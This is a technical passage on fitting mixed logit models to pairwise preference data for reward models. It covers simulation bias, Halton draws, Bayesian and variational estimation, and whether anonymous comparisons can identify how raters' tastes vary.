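|---|---|
| Ordinary logit | −7391.83 |
| Mixed logit with four random coefficients | −7375.34 |
| Mixed logit with the six random coefficients that the test suggested | −7358.93 |
| Ordinary logit with twelve artificial variables | −7356.61 |

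Mixing improves the fit by a statistically clear but small amount per choice. Moving from the ordinary logit to a model with six random coefficients lowers the average log loss from 1.588 to 1.581, compared with 1.792 for guessing uniformly at random among six options. Mixing can still greatly change the predicted substitution between options, because the estimated tastes vary widely.

The estimated spread of the operating cost coefficient is perhaps too wide. The coefficient has a mean of −1.81 and a standard deviation of 4.45, so if tastes are normally distributed, about a third of households would rather pay more to run their car. McFadden and Train suspected that the similarly large effects in the four-coefficient model partly reflected unobserved similarities between vehicles. They also found other combinations of random coefficients that fitted as well or slightly better, which they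 attributed partly to how little discrete choices reveal about unobserved utility.

### What follows for reward models

Return to the raters with an ideal length, and suppose the analyst has only length itself as a feature. Three answers have lengths 1, 2 and 3. Whatever the mixing distribution,

P(medium beats short) + P(medium beats long) = E[σ(β)] + E[σ(−β)] = 1.

If every rater wants a medium-length answer, that answer could win 90% of comparisons against both a short answer and a long one. No distribution of β can produce those win rates when length is the only feature, but adding squared length solves the problem. The theorem applies only if the analyst can add squared length.

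*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2022) gives a general condition for when random coefficients on a fixed set of features can approximate every possible population of rankings, over all pairs and triples of options. The feature vectors must be affinely independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others with weights that sum to one. With n options, this requires at least n − 1 features. In the paper's example of four DVDs described by price and number of helpful reviews, a linear mixed logit cannot approximate 12 of the 24 possible rankings. Adding the squares and the product of the two features allows it to approximate all 24.

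A last layer with 8,192 features can meet the condition for at most 8,193 answers to a prompt, and a policy can write far more. The same coefficients must also work for every other prompt. The model may still fit real raters well, because the condition covers every conceivable population, including very strange ones, but developers have to check the fit on data. Features trained on pooled comparisons especially need checking, because if half the raters like a formal tone and half dislike it, the pooled loss does little to train the network to represent tone.

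Sandomirskiy and colleagues distinguish mixtures over unrestricted utilities, which have the approximation property, from mixtures over linear utilities with fixed features, which generally do not. They note that adding non-linear features narrows the gap between the two but makes the mixing distribution harder to identify.

Assuming a normal distribution restricts the model further. Aouad and colleagues call the normal version the workhorse of the economics literature, but it cannot represent their two-type example, in which an answer with negative average utility wins slightly more than half its comparisons. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, an answer wins more than half its comparisons only if its mean utility is higher than the alternative's. Any normal mixture that reproduces the win rate therefore gets the sign of the mean utility wrong.

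Some recent papers cite the theorem without these qualifications. *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation* (2026) states that the mixed logit can approximate any random utility model, then writes utility as a weighted sum of the observed variables. The claim holds only if utility can also include functions of those variables.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) cites the same property in support of a much narrower model, which has one reward for everyone and a random positive preference strength. Because the strength is always positive, every rater is more likely to choose the answer with the higher shared reward, and so is the majority. The model therefore cannot produce the Condorcet cycle, or even two raters who tend to choose opposite answers. The paper acknowledges in its limitations that it models how strongly raters respond to a shared idea of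 quality, not disagreement about what quality is. The theorem does not support this model as a general account of raters who disagree.

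## What does it cost to compute and fit a mixed logit?

Fitting a mixed logit requires computing an integral for every rater each time the optimiser changes the parameters. Economists have made this take far less computation than it did in the 1990s. Reward models simplify it further because raters compare only two answers at a time. If the coefficients are normally distributed, the probability of one comparison's outcome is a one-dimensional integral, however many features the answers have. More computation is needed when several comparisons come from the same rater.

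Suppose that β is normal with mean b and covariance Σ. Let x be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, d the number of features, and T the number of comparisons a rater makes. The formula for a rater's sequence of choices then becomes

P = E[σ(x₁·β) · … · σ(x_T·β)],

and the log likelihood is the sum of log P over raters.

### Maximum simulated likelihood

The standard method in economics replaces the expectation with an average over R random draws:

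1. For each rater, draw R vectors z of independent standard normal numbers. Turn each one into coefficients β = b + Lz, where L is a matrix with LLᵀ = Σ.
2. For each draw, multiply the logit probabilities of the rater's choices. Average the R products.
3. Take the log of that average and add up the logs over raters.
4. Adjust b and L to raise the total, recompute it, and repeat until no adjustment helps.

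McFadden and Train stress that the analyst must keep the same draws z throughout the optimisation. With new draws at each step, the simulated log-likelihood could rise because of the draws rather than because the parameters had improved. With fixed draws, the simulated probability is smooth in the parameters. Hensher and Greene (2001) note in *The Mixed Logit Model* that it is also always positive, so its log always exists. Each evaluation takes about R times as much computation as for an ordinary logit.

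### The bias from taking the log

The simulated probability is right on average, but its log is too low on average, because the log curve bends downwards and an underestimate lowers it more than an equal overestimate raises it. For independent draws the shortfall is approximately

log P − E[log P̂] ≈ s² / (2RP²),

where P̂ is the simulated probability and s² is the variance, across draws, of the product in step 2.

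In a comparison where x·β has mean 1 and variance 4, the answer with the higher mean reward wins with probability 0.648, and the logit probability has a standard deviation of 0.296 across draws of β. With ten draws, the log of the simulated probability is too low on average, by about 0.010 when that answer wins and 0.035 when it loses. With a hundred draws, both errors are about a tenth as large.

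This error generally grows with the spread of tastes, so it penalizes spread and tends to make the fitted model understate how much raters differ. A constant error would not affect the estimates, because it would not move the maximum of the log-likelihood.

The resulting bias in the estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/R, where R is the number of draws, while their standard errors shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of raters. The ratio of bias to standard error is therefore proportional to √N/R, which approaches zero in large samples only if R grows faster than √N. McFadden and Train warn that in samples of moderate size an analyst probably needs considerably more than √N draws.

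Sándor and Train (2004), in *Quasi-Random Simulation of Discrete Choice Models*, measured the bias on data from 538 customers who each chose one of three vehicles. Their model had five random coefficients, and they treated estimates from 10,000 draws per customer as the true values. The bias averaged 34% of a standard error with 64 random draws and 10% with 512. These percentages grow with the sample size. With 64 draws and a hundred times as many customers, the standard errors would be a tenth as large, so the average bias would exceed three standard errors.

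Simulation also distorts the standard errors. In McFadden and Train's vehicle study, one common formula gave a standard error for the spread of tastes about luggage space that rose from 1.05 with 50 draws to 1.25 with 250, as if extra draws made the estimate less precise. With a robust formula, the standard error fell from 2.77 to 1.66.

McFadden and Train describe the method of simulated moments as an alternative that does not need ever more draws. It sets the parameters so that the gaps between actual choices and simulated probabilities are uncorrelated with a selected set of variables. The simulated probability enters these conditions without a log, so its errors average out across raters even when R stays fixed. The method is usually less precise, although limited simulations suggested that an easily computed version often keeps over 90% of the efficiency of maximum likelihood.

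### What Halton draws save

Halton draws fill the space more evenly than independent random draws, which leave gaps and clumps. In one dimension, the analyst writes the counting numbers in base 2, reverses the digits of each and puts them after the binary point. This gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on, with each new draw falling in a gap between earlier ones. The inverse of the normal distribution function then converts these into normal draws. For more dimensions, the analyst uses a different prime base for each.

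When an average is taken over R random draws, its error falls in proportion to 1/√R, so each additional correct digit takes a hundred times as many draws. With Halton draws, the error falls nearly in proportion to 1/R for smooth functions such as the logit.

In *Quasi-Random Maximum Simulated Likelihood Estimation of the Mixed Multinomial Logit Model*, Bhat tested the saving on 2,000 business trips between Toronto and Montreal. The costs and travel times came from a survey, but Bhat simulated the choices between car, air and train. The error in the table is the average percentage difference between the fitted parameters and those from a much finer calculation.

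| Random coefficients | 2,000 random draws: minutes | Error | Halton draws | Minutes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | 0.5% | 75 | 15 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 345 | 1.1% | 75 | 17 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 409 | 2.7% | 125 | 36 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 455 | 9.0% | 125 | 45 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 501 | 14.2% | 125 | 59 | 6.7% |

Halton draws took between a twentieth and an eighth of the time and were more accurate in every row, but using too few still gave poor results. With five random coefficients, the error was 57% with 25 Halton draws. Each row rests on a single simulated dataset, so small differences mean little. For instance, with three random coefficients, the error rose from 2.5% to 3.7% when Bhat increased the number of Halton draws from 75 to 100.

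Other studies also favour Halton draws over random ones. Train (2000), in *Halton Sequences for Mixed Logit*, found less simulation variance with 100 Halton draws than with 1,000 random ones, though Train wanted further checks that the result was not a quirk. In Sándor and Train's experiment, 64 Halton draws reduced the bias to 11–12% of a standard error, about the same as 512 random draws. Among several designs that also spread points evenly across all dimensions together, the best reduced the bias to 6%.

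The R package choicer now takes 0.24 seconds to fit a model with two correlated random coefficients to 2,000 simulated choices with 100 Halton draws, according to its guide, *Mixed logit and preference heterogeneity*. Bhat's nearest equivalent took 17 minutes on a 300 MHz Pentium II.

However, Halton draws do not work in thousands of dimensions. Sándor and Train point out that the draws based on the primes 17 and 19, only the seventh and eighth dimensions, are already highly correlated over long stretches. With 2,880 random coefficients, the last base would be a prime of about 26,000, so a rater's 125 consecutive draws in that dimension would normally cover no more than half a percent of the unit interval.

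A small number of draws can also hide a flaw in the model. Chiou and Walker, in *Masking Identification of Discrete Choice Models under Simulation Methods*, give examples in which estimates look well determined only because the analyst used too few draws. An analyst should therefore increase the number of draws, R, until the estimates stop changing.

### Why the likelihood is no longer concave

Unlike an ordinary logit, a mixed logit does not have a concave log likelihood, so a local maximum may not be the global one. With a single random coefficient b + sz, where z is standard normal, s and −s give the same likelihood because z is symmetric around zero. If the likelihood is higher at s = 2 than at s = 0, it has the same higher value at s = −2, so the log likelihood dips between the two, which a concave function cannot do. The slope in s is also zero at s = 0, so a gradient-based optimiser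 that starts with no heterogeneity will leave s at zero.

More generally, let ℓ be the log probability of a rater's choices for a given z. The matrix of second derivatives of log P is

average of the second derivatives of ℓ + variance of the slope of ℓ,

where both the average and the variance weight each z by how well it explains the rater's choices. When β is linear in the parameters, as it is here, the first term is never positive in any direction and the second is never negative. Whether the sum is negative depends on the data.

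The difficulty in fitting comes from the spread of tastes, Σ. With Σ fixed, the log likelihood is concave in the mean, b. This follows from Prékopa's theorem, that integrating a log-concave function over some of its variables leaves a log-concave function. The argument requires a log-concave mixing distribution, such as the normal, so it fails when raters fall into separate types.

*On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths* (Huber and Train, 2000) reports little difficulty in finding the maximum of the likelihood with normal coefficients, but with log-normal ones the optimiser often stalled before reaching it. The choicer guide recommends starting from the ordinary logit's estimates and trying several starting values.

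### Hierarchical Bayes

Bayesian estimation avoids both the integral and the climb. It treats b, Σ and every rater's own β as unknown, and draws samples from their joint distribution given the data. The usual method, Gibbs sampling, updates one group of unknowns at a time. With normal coefficients and a flat prior on b, each sweep has three steps:

1. Draw b from a normal distribution centred on the average of the raters' current coefficients, with covariance Σ/N.
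2. Draw Σ from an inverse Wishart distribution, a standard distribution over covariance matrices, based on how far the raters' coefficients lie from b.
3. For each rater, propose a small random change to β. Compute the logit probability of the rater's choices times the normal density of β, before and after the change. Accept the change if the product rises, and otherwise accept it with probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old.

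The third step needs only ordinary logits, but the method needs many sweeps because each one moves the coefficients only a little. In *Bayesian Flexible Modelling of Mixed Logit Models*, Scaccia and Marcucci fitted 750 survey choices made by 50 bus users in Urbino. They ran 100,000 sweeps and discarded the first half. That run must have evaluated at least 75 million choice probabilities.

Huber and Train compared Bayesian and simulated-likelihood estimation on 361 households that each made 12 choices among electricity suppliers. They fitted a model with six random coefficients to 11 of the choices and predicted the twelfth. Across households, the two methods' price coefficients had a correlation of 0.975, and the other coefficients agreed even more closely. The Bayesian estimates predicted 71% of the held-out choices and the simulated-likelihood estimates 72%. An analyst can therefore use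 whichever method is more convenient, at least for models of this size.

Bayesian estimation is more convenient when there are many coefficients. Maximising the simulated likelihood requires a derivative for every entry of the covariance matrix Σ, and Huber and Train say the run time rises exponentially with the number of coefficients. "Exponentially" is probably too strong, since the number of entries grows only with the square of the number of coefficients. Still, the computation was slow enough that analysts often set the correlations between coefficients to zero. A Gibbs sampler handles a full Σ almost as easily as a restricted one.

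### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the sampling with optimisation. For each rater, the analyst picks a simple distribution q, usually normal, to approximate what the choices reveal about that rater's β. Jensen's inequality then gives a lower bound on the log probability:

log P ≥ Σₜ E_q[log σ(xₜ·β)] − KL(q ‖ N(b, Σ)).

The first term rewards a q that explains the rater's choices, and the second penalises a q that is far from the population distribution. The analyst raises the bound by adjusting b, Σ and all the q's. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from q to the true distribution of the rater's β given their choices, so the method works well when that distribution is close to normal. Otherwise, the bound can peak at different parameter values from the likelihood.

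The log now applies to each comparison separately. With a normal q, every term in the sum is a one-dimensional average, even if the rater made hundreds of comparisons.

Braun and McAuliffe (2007), in *Variational inference for large-scale models of discrete choice*, fit the model by solving a sequence of convex problems, although the whole problem is not necessarily convex. They matched the accuracy of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of methods that includes Gibbs sampling, with a small fraction of the computation. *Stochastic variational inference for large-scale discrete choice models using adaptive batch sizes* (2014) extends the approach to small batches of data, which developers also use to train neural networks.

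Giving every person their own q means storing and fitting a mean and covariance for each. *Scaling Bayesian inference of mixed multinomial logit models to very large datasets* (Rodrigues, 2020) uses amortised inference instead, where a neural network takes a person's choices and outputs that person's q. Running on graphics processors, this method was several orders of magnitude faster than simulated likelihood and MCMC on large simulated datasets, with no loss of accuracy.

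*Conjugating Variational Inference for Large Mixed Multinomial Logit Models and Consumer Choice* (2026) tests a new variational method on simulated data with up to a million observations, more than the 160,800 and 200,000 comparisons in the reward-model experiments of Shirali and Aouad and their colleagues. At a million observations, the method was between 107% and 328% faster than two earlier variational methods. It closely reproduced the distributions from MCMC for a representative group of consumers, as did one of the earlier methods. Preference datasets are therefore no longer too large to fit a mixed logit with a modest number of random coefficients.

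### One comparison needs a one-dimensional integral

Most of this machinery is unnecessary for a single pairwise comparison. The probability depends on β only through x·β, which is a weighted sum of normal variables and so is itself normal, with mean m = x·b and variance v = xᵀΣx. The probability that the first answer wins is

P(A beats B) = E[σ(m + √v · z)],

where z is one standard normal number. The formula has the same form for two features and for 8,192. A choice among six vehicles, by contrast, depends on five differences in utility and can require a five-dimensional integral.

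Quadrature approximates a one-dimensional integral by a weighted average of the function at a few well-chosen points. With m = 1 and v = 4, Gauss–Hermite quadrature gives 0.665 with three points, 0.652 with five and 0.649 with seven, while the exact value is 0.648. If all raters had the mean coefficients, the probability would be σ(1), or 0.731, so differences between raters pull the win rate towards one half.

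There is also a simple approximation:

P(A beats B) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

It comes from the probit model, which replaces the Gumbel disturbances with normal ones. Suppose the difference between the two disturbances is normal with variance 1. The first answer wins when m + √v · z plus that difference is positive. This sum is normal with mean m and variance 1 + v, so the probability is exactly

Φ(m / √(1 + v)),

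where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The logistic function σ(t) is close to Φ(t√(π/8)), which has the same slope at zero. Substituting one for the other, averaging exactly and substituting back gives the approximation. In the example, it gives σ(0.624), or 0.651, and it is within two percentage points of the exact value for any m and v.

A developer with anonymous data could therefore fit a normal mixed logit by replacing σ(m) with this expression in the usual loss. This adds one variance calculation per comparison.

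### Several comparisons by one rater

All of a rater's comparisons share one draw of β, so the analyst has to average the product of their logit probabilities over β. With T comparisons, the product depends on β only through the T numbers x₁·β to x_T·β. If β has d entries, the integral therefore has min(T, d) dimensions when Σ has full rank and the feature differences are linearly independent. For ten comparisons and at least ten entries in β, using seven quadrature points per dimension requires 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, evaluations. In Bhat's early work, four points per dimension took 65 minutes with three random coefficients. With five coefficients, computing time limited Bhat to two points per dimension, and the parameter estimates were off by 42%.

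Normal noise does not help here, because the joint probability of several probit choices has no closed form in general.

Simulation avoids the grid, but the more comparisons a rater makes, the fewer random draws from the population resemble that rater. Suppose the comparisons involve unrelated tastes, each comparison has m = 1 and v = 4, and the rater always picks the likelier answer. Simulating the joint probability with a typical error of 10% then takes about 21 independent draws for one comparison, 570 for ten and 1.3 million for 50. If tastes really were unrelated, the analyst could compute each factor separately, but related tastes in many dimensions lead to the same problem. The choicer guide mentions 1,000 Halton draws per person for ten choices each, although that model has only two random coefficients. One remedy is importance sampling, which draws coefficients close to those that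 fit the rater's choices and then reweights the draws to correct for this.

An analyst could also treat every comparison as if it came from a different rater. Each integral is then one-dimensional again, and if the model is correctly specified, the estimates still converge to the right values, but they are less precise. In choicer's simulation of 300 people with six choices each, ignoring which choices came from the same person made the standard errors 1.6 to 1.9 times as large for the covariance parameters and at most about 20% larger for the mean parameters.

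A compromise is to multiply the joint probabilities of pairs of choices, so that no integral covers all T choices. Bhat and Sidharthan (2011) tested this composite likelihood on mixed probit models, using analytic approximations instead of simulation. It recovered the parameters much more accurately than simulated likelihood. Bhat (2011), in *The MACML Estimation of the Normally-Mixed Multinomial Logit Model*, developed a version for logits with normally distributed coefficients.

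### Low-rank covariance

A full covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate because it has so many free entries. With the 2,880 features that Aouad and colleagues used, there are 2,880 × 2,881 / 2 = 4,148,640 of them. Storing them takes only about 17 megabytes, but there may not be enough data to estimate them. With a dataset of 200,000 comparisons, there would be about 21 entries to estimate for every comparison.

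Setting all the correlations to zero leaves 2,880 variances to estimate. This may be reasonable when each feature has its own meaning, such as price or range. But the features in a network's last layer don't have their own meanings, and the network could produce the same rewards from a rotated set of features, in which the same tastes would be correlated. The integral also still has min(T, d) dimensions when Σ is diagonal.

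The better remedy is to let raters differ in only a few directions. McFadden and Train write the coefficients as β = b + Lz, where z has k independent entries and L is a d × k matrix of "factor loadings". The covariance Σ = LLᵀ then has rank at most k. With k = 5, L has 14,400 entries, of which ten are redundant because rotating the five directions leaves Σ unchanged. The variance for a comparison is the squared length of Lᵀx, which takes about dk multiplications to compute.

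The integral for a rater who made T comparisons now has only min(T, k) dimensions. With k = 2, a grid of seven points per dimension has 49 points, whether the rater made two comparisons or 200. A rater with many comparisons needs a finer grid, though, because the product of the choice probabilities is more sharply peaked. MixDPO lets only the preference strength vary, so its integral always has one dimension.

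The restriction assumes that raters differ only along the k directions. An analyst can relax it by adding a separate variance for each feature, but Σ then has full rank and the integral again has min(T, d) dimensions. The simulation studies in which a few factors were enough did not use features from a language model.

### Training the features at the same time

Developers usually train the network along with the coefficients. With a low-rank mixture, a rater's reward for an answer is

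r₀ + z₁r₁ + … + z_k r_k,

where r₀ is the average reward and each of the other terms is a direction of disagreement. The network needs k + 1 outputs instead of one. There is no longer a separate Σ to estimate, because doubling the spread of a taste has the same effect as doubling the corresponding output. The developer can fix every z at variance one and let the network learn the scale.

The integral adds very little computation to training such a network. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations per token. Once it has scored both answers, combining the outputs for 1,000 draws of five tastes takes about 10,000 more operations. Gibbs sampling is much less suitable because it would have to sample billions of network weights as well as the raters' z. A developer could still use it to sample z with the network frozen.

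Mixed logits are harder to train in batches. Developers normally shuffle comparisons and train on a few at a time, but in a mixed logit the log applies to the average of a product over all of a rater's comparisons, so an exact gradient needs all of them together. For a rater with 50 comparisons, that means processing 100 answers in one training step. The variational bound is a sum over comparisons, so developers can shuffle them as usual, but they must keep an approximate distribution of z for each rater or train a second network to predict it, as Rodrigues did.

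This kind of training also has simulation bias. Taking new draws at every step averages out the noise in the gradient, but each step still uses the log of an average over R draws, which is too low by the same amount as before. Using more draws per step reduces the bias and adds little computation when raters differ in only a few directions.

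## Can comparison data reveal how preferences are distributed?

Anonymous comparisons of two answers can reveal the average of the raters' coefficients, under fairly strong assumptions, but not how widely the coefficients vary, even with more data or faster computers. Developers can get the missing information by recording which labels came from the same rater, or by asking raters to choose among three answers.

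Two published results on this question seem to conflict but are compatible, because they rest on different assumptions about the raters' utilities and the number of options. Economists have proved that choices identify the whole mixing distribution of a random-coefficients logit, while Shirali and colleagues have proved that anonymous comparisons are not enough for an algorithm to learn even how to rank answers by average utility.

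### How choices can identify the mixing distribution

*The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* (Bajari, Fox and colleagues, 2009) studies shoppers who choose one of several products or buy nothing. It assumes that tastes are independent of the features on offer and that the features vary continuously in some region around zero, however small. The moments of β, such as E[β] and E[β²], must be finite and not grow too fast. The paper assumes nothing else about the shape of the mixing distribution.

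Their proof recovers the moments one at a time. Take a single feature, and set it to x for one option and to zero for all the others. Let g(xβ) be the chance that a person with coefficient β picks that option. The share of the population that picks it is P(x) = E[g(xβ)], and differentiating l times at x = 0 gives

P⁽ˡ⁾(0) = g⁽ˡ⁾(0) · E[βˡ].

The left side comes from the data and g⁽ˡ⁾(0) comes from the logit formula, so dividing the left side by g⁽ˡ⁾(0) gives the moment. With several features, cross-derivatives give moments such as E[β₁β₂]. Under the growth condition, the full set of moments determines the distribution.

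The division fails if a derivative of g is zero. For a choice among J + 1 options, each derivative at zero is proportional to a polynomial in J with leading coefficient 1 and constant term 1 or −1. The only positive whole number that can make such a polynomial zero is J = 1, a choice between two options. The theorem therefore requires at least three options, but ordinary preference data have two. The published version, by Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), adds a second argument, also for the multinomial logit.

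For raters, the independence assumption holds if the developer assigns prompts at random, but it may fail on a platform where people write their own prompts, because their tastes may be related to what they ask.

### Why pairs hide the spread of tastes

For two answers, g is the logistic function σ, and σ(t) − ½ is an odd function: changing the sign of t changes only the sign of the result. Near zero,

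σ(t) = ½ + t/4 − t³/48 + t⁵/480 − …

Replacing t with xβ and averaging over raters gives

P(x) = ½ + x·E[β]/4 − x³·E[β³]/48 + x⁵·E[β⁵]/480 − …

The slope of the win probability at a feature difference of zero is a quarter of the mean coefficient. No even moment, including the second, appears in the series expansion around that point. If every rater has a coefficient of 0, each answer wins half the time. The same is true if half the raters have +1 and half have −1, or if half have +10 and half have −10. Even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, an analyst could not distinguish raters who have no preference from raters split evenly between two strong, opposite preferences.

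The same cancellation occurs whenever the noise terms for the two answers are independent draws from the same distribution, Gumbel or not, because their difference is then symmetric around zero.

The problem also arises when the split is uneven. Two raters with exactly opposite coefficients cancel each other out in every comparison, so replacing them with two indifferent raters changes no win rate. Suppose 60% of raters put a weight of 2 on brevity and 40% put a weight of −2 on it. Replacing the 40% and an equal number of their opponents with indifferent raters leaves 20% with a weight of 2 and 80% who are indifferent. In both populations the mean weight is 0.4, and an answer that is one unit briefer wins 57.6% of comparisons. But the variance is 3.84 in the divided population and 0.64 in the mostly indifferent one.

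Anonymous comparisons can't reveal even the share of raters who dislike a feature. If coefficients are normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 4, about 31% of raters have a negative coefficient. If we pair each of these raters with one who has the opposite coefficient and set both coefficients to zero, we get a population in which nobody dislikes the feature and about 62% don't care about it. Both populations fit anonymous comparisons equally well.

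An analyst who assumes a normal distribution will usually get an estimate of the variance anyway. For a normal coefficient with mean m and variance v, the third moment is m³ + 3mv, so

v = (E[β³] − m³) / (3m).

In the example with 60% and 40% of raters, E[β³] is 1.6, and matching the first and third moments gives a variance of (1.6 − 0.064)/1.2 = 1.28, which is wrong for both populations. This number comes from assuming a normal distribution, which ties the variance to the third moment. If the mean is zero, the formula divides by zero, and the variance is not identified even if tastes are normally distributed.

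Bajari and colleagues wanted to reassure economists that their models had not depended on normality for identification. With anonymous pairs, however, the spread of preferences is identified only by assuming normality or making another assumption that has the same effect.

They recognise the problem with two options and propose a remedy, which is to assume that a person's coefficients on different features are independent. Then E[β₁β₂²] = E[β₁]·E[β₂²], so

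E[β₂²] = E[β₁β₂²] / E[β₁],

and both quantities on the right are odd moments, which pairs do reveal. This requires E[β₁] to be nonzero, a condition they don't state. It also cannot help when there is only one feature. For the last layer of a language model, independence is even harder to defend than zero correlations, because it is a stronger assumption.

A known constant term also helps. Suppose all raters pick the answer they see first 60% of the time when the answers have equal rewards. If every coefficient is 0, the first answer wins 60% of comparisons. If half the coefficients are +10 and half are −10, and the answers differ by one unit, strong preferences outweigh this bias and the first answer wins only 50%. A developer could use this effect only by recording the order of the answers and assuming that everyone has the same position bias.

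Kim (2014), in *Identification of the Distribution of Random Coefficients*, lists the binary logit among the models for which the distribution of coefficients can be identified from choices. For comparisons between two answers, this holds only with a constant term or a restriction on the coefficients. Otherwise, raters split evenly between coefficients of 1 and −1 would produce the same data as raters split evenly between 10 and −10, because each answer would be chosen half the time in both cases.

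### Average utility is identified only if answers can differ a little

The slope at zero reveals the mean coefficient, which determines how answers rank by average utility if utility is linear. Yet Shirali and colleagues proved (Proposition 5.1) that no algorithm can learn this ranking without information about who gave each label.

Mixed logit models allow each rater type to assign any utility to any answer. In the earlier two-type example, an answer with negative average utility won slightly more than half its comparisons, as it would if every rater slightly preferred it. We cannot distinguish these two cases by comparing the same two answers again.

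Linear utility rules this out because the same weights apply to large and small differences between answers. When two answers barely differ, every rater's choice probability lies on the nearly straight part of the logistic curve, where averaging choice probabilities amounts to averaging utilities. If the two-type example is treated as one feature with weights of 1 and −5, the answer with more of the feature wins 48.1% of comparisons when the answers differ by a tenth of a unit, which matches the sign of the average utility difference. It wins more than half only when the difference exceeds about 0.89, so a developer who compares only answers a full unit apart would get the wrong sign.

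The feature must also vary continuously. If caution means only whether an answer has a warning, the difference between two answers is 1, 0 or −1, and the data give only one informative win rate. Assuming linear utility then adds no restriction, so the average is again unidentified. Bajari and colleagues knew of no work on identifying random coefficients for discrete features in discrete choice models. Text has a similar problem, because changing even one word makes the last-layer features jump by a finite amount.

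The identification theorem also conflicts with McFadden and Train's approximation theorem, which may require squares and products of the original features. Iaria and Wang (2024), in *Real Analytic Discrete Choice Models of Demand*, point out that the identification theorem excludes interactions among features. The differences in length and squared length between two answers cannot vary freely around zero, because answers of equal length also have equal squared lengths.

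The mean survives this particular problem. If utility is β₁ℓ + β₂ℓ², then lengthening an answer slightly from length ℓ changes the win rate at a rate of

(E[β₁] + 2ℓ·E[β₂]) / 4.

Measuring this at two lengths gives two equations for the two means. More generally, if every rater's utility is smooth in length, a developer could add up many small differences to get the gap in average utility between a short answer and a long one. Utility doesn't have to be linear for this to work, as long as there is a path of small steps from one answer to the other and raters' noise stays equally large along the way. Real raters may not meet the noise condition, because people comparing two nearly identical answers may attend to the one word that differs, or not try at all.

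### Identified is not the same as learnable

Shirali and colleagues define "learnable" more strictly than economists define "identified". Their definition requires an algorithm that beats chance by a fixed margin, using a number of comparisons that can depend on the raters' average utilities but not on how individual raters differ.

One proof shows why this is so demanding. It takes any population, multiplies everyone's utilities by γ, and adds indifferent raters until the original members make up only 1/γ of the total. Average utility stays the same, but as γ grows, nearly all labels become coin flips. The algorithm must still succeed with the same number of comparisons, whatever the true ranking. Given pure coin flips, it would therefore have to produce every possible ranking with a probability above chance, which is impossible because those probabilities would sum to more than one.

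The same argument works when utility is linear. If every rater has a coefficient of 1, an answer that is one unit better wins 73.1% of the time. If 1% of raters have a coefficient of 100 and the rest are indifferent, the mean is still 1, but the answer wins 50.5% of the time. It takes about 40,000 comparisons for that difference from 50% to reach two standard errors. If instead one rater in 10,000 has a coefficient of 10,000, it takes about 400 million. So with linear utility, the average is identified but not learnable in Shirali and colleagues' sense.

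In the linear case, this obstacle disappears if no rater's coefficient can exceed a known limit. Some finite number of comparisons is then enough for every population with a given mean, although that number may be very large if the limit is high. Such a limit does not help when answers can have arbitrary utilities, because no utility in the two-type example exceeds 5.

The two-type example requires a moderate number of comparisons, about 2,700 when the answers differ by a tenth of a unit, to put the 48.1% win rate two standard errors below one half. That number covers only one feature, though, and the developer must have enough pairs of answers that differ slightly in that feature and in nothing else.

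### Two labels from the same rater

Shirali and colleagues prove (Proposition 5.2) that no M-estimator can consistently estimate, from anonymous data, the variance across raters of the difference in utility between two answers. An M-estimator is any method that minimises a sum of losses, one per observation, as maximum likelihood does. They average the loss over raters and show that the result depends on the raters only through the pooled win rates. Two populations with the same win rates but different variances therefore lead to the same estimate.

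The restriction to M-estimators seems unnecessary. If each label comes from an independently drawn rater, the pooled win rates determine the whole distribution of the data, so no method can separate the two populations. The result is also compatible with the normal mixed logit, which identifies the variance through an assumption that Shirali and colleagues do not make.

Linked data change this. Suppose a rater makes one comparison with feature difference x and another with feature difference z. The chance that this rater picks the first answer both times is

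J(x, z) = E[σ(x·β) σ(z·β)] ≈ ¼ + (x + z)·E[β]/8 + xᵀE[ββᵀ]z/16

when x and z are small. The last term contains the second moments. Differentiating once with respect to a feature in x and once with respect to a feature in z gives the matching entry of E[ββᵀ], divided by 16. Subtracting the products of the means leaves the covariance matrix.

In the earlier example, the briefer answer had a 57.6% win rate in both the divided population and the mostly indifferent one. The chance that one rater picks the briefer answer twice is 47.1% in the divided population and 35.5% in the mostly indifferent one, so the two are easy to tell apart when labels are linked by rater.

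Two labels per rater are also enough for the remaining moments. Any even number from two upwards is the sum of two odd numbers, such as 4 = 1 + 3, and the odd derivatives of σ at zero are never zero, so an analyst can get a fourth moment by differentiating once with respect to one comparison and three times with respect to the other. Under the conditions that Bajari and colleagues use for features and moments, two labels from each rater identify the whole mixing distribution, with no assumption about its shape. An analyst still needs many raters to learn how raters are distributed, so many labels from a few people are not a substitute.

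Shirali and colleagues use the same idea without linear features. They train a model to predict the chance that one rater picks the second answer in each of two given comparisons. In their Lemma 5.3, J₁ is the model's prediction when both comparisons are the same and in the same order, and J₂ is its prediction when the answers swap places in one of them. J₁ + J₂ is then the ordinary win rate, and the estimated variance of the utility difference is

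V = (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(Δ̄)²,

where Δ̄ is the average utility difference. The numerator is the variance of the raters' choice probabilities. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve converts it into a variance of utilities. When Δ̄ is zero, the slope is ¼, which gives the same factor of 16 as the mixed derivative. They use the result to correct the loss function of DPO.

The conversion treats the logistic curve as a straight line, which is a poor approximation when raters disagree strongly. The value of the short answer minus that of the cautious one is 2 for Ines, 1 for Tom and −4 for Wei, so the true variance of the difference is 6.9, but the formula gives 2.4 even when J₁ and J₂ are exact. Choice probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most ¼, which limits the estimate to at most 4 when Δ̄ = 0.

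With linear features, an analyst can again compare closer answers and scale up the result. If the two answers differed by a tenth as much in each feature, the same formula would give 6.8 after scaling, which is nearly right. But the signal would be much weaker, so it would take about 14,000 raters with two labels each to show that the three rater types differ, instead of around ten.

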